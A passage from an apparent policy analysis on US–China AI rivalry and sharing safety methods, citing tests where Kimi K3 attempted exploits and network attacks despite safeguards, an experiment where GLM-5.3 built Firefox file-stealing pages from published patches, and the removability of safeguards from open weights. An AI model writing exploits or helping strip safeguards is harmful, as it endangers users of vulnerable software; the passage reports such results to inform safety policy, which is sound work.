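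Tests give firmer evidence, but only about misuse. AISI and CAISI found that K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying to write exploits or attack a network. They published this on 23 July, four days before Moonshot's deadline for releasing the weights, and Moonshot released them anyway. AISI's December test of K3.1 Pro recorded no refusals either. American models did better at the attacks, but the testers had switched off those models' safeguards to measure their full ability. The comparison therefore shows that the public versions of the American models have safeguards, but not how much better those safeguards are.

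Safeguards are also less effective once a developer publishes a model's weights. AISI points out that users can then remove them and that the developer cannot withdraw the model. Many American safety measures, such as filters that block dangerous requests or monitoring that flags suspicious customers, work only while the company runs the model itself. If a Chinese developer copied all of these measures but published its weights, they would protect almost no one beyond the users of its own website.

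Bogaart and colleagues describe an experiment in which Epoch AI's researchers gave GLM-5.3 the published fixes for flaws in the Firefox browser before the fixes had reached users. The model worked backwards from the fixes to build web pages that could steal files from a visitor's computer. It succeeded without human help against six recent versions of Firefox, at a cost of about $1,000 each, but the same method failed against Chrome. Such theft is much less severe than the disasters in the race models, but it is a real case of a laggard's model creating a hazard for people in every country.

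None of these tests compares the two countries on loss of control, the risk that most of the models address. A government deciding whether to share alignment methods with China would have little independent evidence of how much Chinese systems need them.

### The leader's limits

Anthropic sells Claude Fable 5.2 to the public with strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. It offers the same underlying model, as Claude Mythos 5.2, only to organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research that apply for access. This safety limit reduces Anthropic's sales, since the company is turning away customers who would pay for the unrestricted version.

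But the restriction limits who may use a model that Anthropic had already built. In terms of the formula min(*T*, *S*), the company reached its chosen capability and then restricted sales. Better safeguards would let it sell the full model more widely. The revenue could buy computing power, but the safeguards would not remove a barrier to building the next system. Restricted access is therefore weak evidence that safety is slowing American development.

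Anthropic's promise to delay dangerous models might slow development, but only if the company believes it has a significant lead. Its closest rival is another American company, OpenAI, whose GPT-6 Astra had already scored 169 on Epoch's index when Anthropic's Fable 5.2 scored 174. The frontier usually takes about four months to advance 5 points. A longer lead over China would do little to make the promise take effect while OpenAI was that close.

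Restrictions on use can also slow the laggard. According to The Decoder, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's models, which means training a model on their answers. The outlet suggests that distillation may explain why K3 was so much weaker at hacking than at other tasks. A model that refuses to write exploits gives a copier no exploits to learn from. If so, some American safeguards protect the lead as well as the public. The protection did not last long, as K3.1 Pro was much better at hacking three months later.

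### The laggard's limits

K3.1 Pro is also the clearest case of a Chinese developer giving up capability for safety. Moonshot removed cyberattack-related material from the model's training data and reinforcement learning exercises, while keeping general coding skills. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 per cent. The earlier model had scored 33 per cent.

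The cut doubled K3.1 Pro's failure rate on the test, from 9.5 to 19 per cent, but reversed only about a sixth of the improvement over K3. It made the model less dangerous than it would have been, though still far more dangerous than K3. AISI tested the reduced version and found it as good at network attacks as Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic's restricted model from June.

Moonshot said it aims not to publish weights that "would extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026). This unusual rule sets no fixed level of risk. If the frontier includes private American models, each American advance raises the limit, and a developer several months behind will rarely reach it. If the frontier includes only models that anyone can download, Moonshot will often reach the limit because it leads that category. Moonshot also argues that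 open models improve security by helping more organisations find and fix flaws in their own software, so it has reasons not to reduce its models' cyber capability too much.

The Chinese government may impose limits of its own. In October 2026, it proposed banning exports of AI technology that generates malware and restricting exports of AI tools that search for software flaws. The draft mentions the danger to critical infrastructure and core government systems. Published models are immediately available abroad, so if regulators treat publishing weights as an export, the final rules could make Moonshot's voluntary cut mandatory.

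There is no clear public case of a Chinese developer delaying a model for safety. Moonshot published the weights of each of its two models 11 or 12 days after launch, but it announced the dates in advance and gave no safety reason. The lack of public cases is limited evidence, because a company in either country that quietly decided not to train a dangerous model would leave no public trace.

The evidence that chips limit China is stronger. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China. China's share is about a seventh of the American share, which would allow a little over a third of the research speed by the square-root rule in Gan's simulations. Mowshowitz's reading of K3 also fits, since he judges that Moonshot is further behind in pre-training, the first and usually most expensive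 stage of building a model, than in the later stages that refine it.

In general capability, then, China looks like a laggard at its technical limit. Its developers seem to build the best models their chips allow, though they seem to hold back a little in one dangerous subject. But this judgement is about companies, while the theoretical models describe states. If the Chinese government took over the most advanced projects, it might be either more cautious or less cautious than Moonshot.

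### Which safety methods cross the border

Reinforcement learning from human feedback is a clear example of a safety method that has spread. Researchers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind did much of the early work, and Chinese researchers developed the method further. *Safe RLHF*, a 2023 paper by Josef Dai and colleagues at Peking University, describes training one model to score how helpful an answer is and another to score how harmful it is, so that a developer can increase helpfulness while keeping harm within a limit.

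Such training also improves performance, which probably explains much of its uptake. A developer that wants only a better product will adopt a method that makes the product obey instructions, but it has no such motive to adopt one that costs money and makes the model refuse paying customers. This is the strongest reason to doubt that sharing would help with a reckless laggard. K3 is evidence for that doubt, because it attempted the attacks even though ways of making models refuse dangerous requests were widely known by July 2026.

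The gain in performance also creates a problem for the leader. A careless laggard is most likely to adopt the safety methods that make its models more useful, but those methods could also shorten the lead. Methods that only reduce danger are safer to share but more likely to go unused.

K3.1 Pro is an exception. Moonshot accepted a lower score on a test that developers use to advertise their models, at a time of growing public concern about AI-powered hacking. It gave up little by doing so, because the model kept the coding skills that customers pay for. It is unclear whether Moonshot took the idea from foreign research or what persuaded it to act. The episode suggests that a lagging developer will use a method whose only benefit is reducing danger if it gives up little by doing so and has a reputation to protect.

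Knowledge also flows from China to the United States. Bucknall and colleagues' main example is a capability advance, deep residual networks, which a team led by Kaiming He introduced in 2015 at Microsoft's research laboratory in Beijing. The technique made it practical to train much deeper neural networks and advanced the whole field. Microsoft's investment in the laboratory also gave the Chinese technology industry a considerable boost. Co-authorship of safety research shows that the two countries exchange ideas, but not which side learns more.

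To test adoption fairly, researchers would have to go through Chinese developers' technical reports, list the published safety methods each developer used, and check the resulting models. They would also have to compare expensive methods with cheap ones. Without such a survey, Gan's assumption that the laggard adopts half of the leader's safety progress is only a guess.

### Which research is safer to share

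Bucknall and colleagues ask whether joint work in four areas could advance dangerous capabilities everywhere, help the rival in particular, reveal other secrets, or give a partner the chance to do harm. The table lists the main risks they see in each area and a form of cooperation that would avoid some of those risks.

| Area | Main risks | Safer form |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | Inspectors learn about chips and data-centre security; a partner hides a backdoor | Open development, with rewards for finding flaws |
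| Protocols | A state bends the standards to its own advantage | Writing down practices both sides already know |
| Infrastructure | Computing power and software also serve capability research | Shared software for running safety tests |
| Evaluations | Ways of drawing out a model's full ability also improve it; some tests need security secrets | Tests for false or biased answers |

In evaluations, safety can be hard to separate from capability. A tester who wants to know how dangerous a model could become has to get the best possible performance from it. Telling a model to "think step by step" helps with this, but it also made models much better at many ordinary tasks, and developers later built the instruction into some products. Sharing a thorough test for hacking ability might likewise teach a rival how to get more of that ability from its own models.

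Bucknall and colleagues compare only the risks of cooperation and leave the benefits to later research. This matters because the areas they consider safest do little by themselves to make a rival's models less dangerous. A protocol that records what both sides already know doesn't give the lagging power any new methods. Verification doesn't make its systems safer either, but it could show each government that the other was being careful, which would weaken the motive to deploy first.

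Bucknall and colleagues suggest some more practical steps within the four areas. The two countries could develop common standards for protecting model weights from theft without revealing how any company protects its own. They could agree on what counts as an AI incident and what to report. They could also compare ways of testing the systems that monitor and control AI, which the researchers think carries less risk than testing the models' abilities directly. Better monitoring would make a laggard safer without necessarily making its model more capable.

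Alignment training is not one of the four areas. It may offer the largest gains in both safety and usefulness, so estimates of those gains would be most valuable there.

The two governments have so far kept mostly to general principles. The American and Chinese presidents first discussed AI at a summit in 2023, and officials held a meeting on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, the two presidents agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Experts from both countries also contributed to an international scientific report on AI safety, but neither the talks nor the report required either side to give the other a technical method.

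### What each side could expect to gain

The Moonshot case gives a rough way to place China between the cautious and the reckless laggard of the worked example. Moonshot stopped at 81 on the hacking test, about 90 per cent of the 90.5 it could have reached. If the laggard in the example, whose ceiling is 7, held back by the same proportion, it would build 6.3 before receiving the leader's methods and 7 afterwards.

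The leader's payoff would fall by 0.015 and the laggard's would rise by 0.032. The leader would break even if the separate harm from a disaster were about 0.9 times the value of full control, compared with 20 times if the laggard were fully cautious. With Gan's values, which set that harm at a quarter of the value of control, the leader would still lose slightly. A leading government that saw a disaster as about as bad as losing the contest would gain.

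A test score is not the same as capability in that example, and hacking is the only subject where Moonshot is known to have held back. It seems to have held back less in most other subjects, which would make sharing better for the leader. The estimate also assumes that the laggard uses the methods, and neither side gains anything if it does not.

Each country's share of the benefit would depend a good deal on the method. A way to monitor AI agents inside a company would mainly reduce danger, and if Chinese developers used it, both countries would gain about equally from the lower risk of a shared disaster. A training method that made agents more reliable would probably spread faster and help China more, because Chinese developers could use it to build better products with limited computing power.

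Safeguards that survive the release of a model's weights could protect American users from attacks like the one on Firefox. They might also persuade Moonshot to restore the material missing from its training data, recovering up to 9.5 points on the test. The United States would then benefit if the safeguards withstood attempts to remove them. If they failed, anyone could download a model better at hacking than the one Moonshot was willing to publish in 2026.
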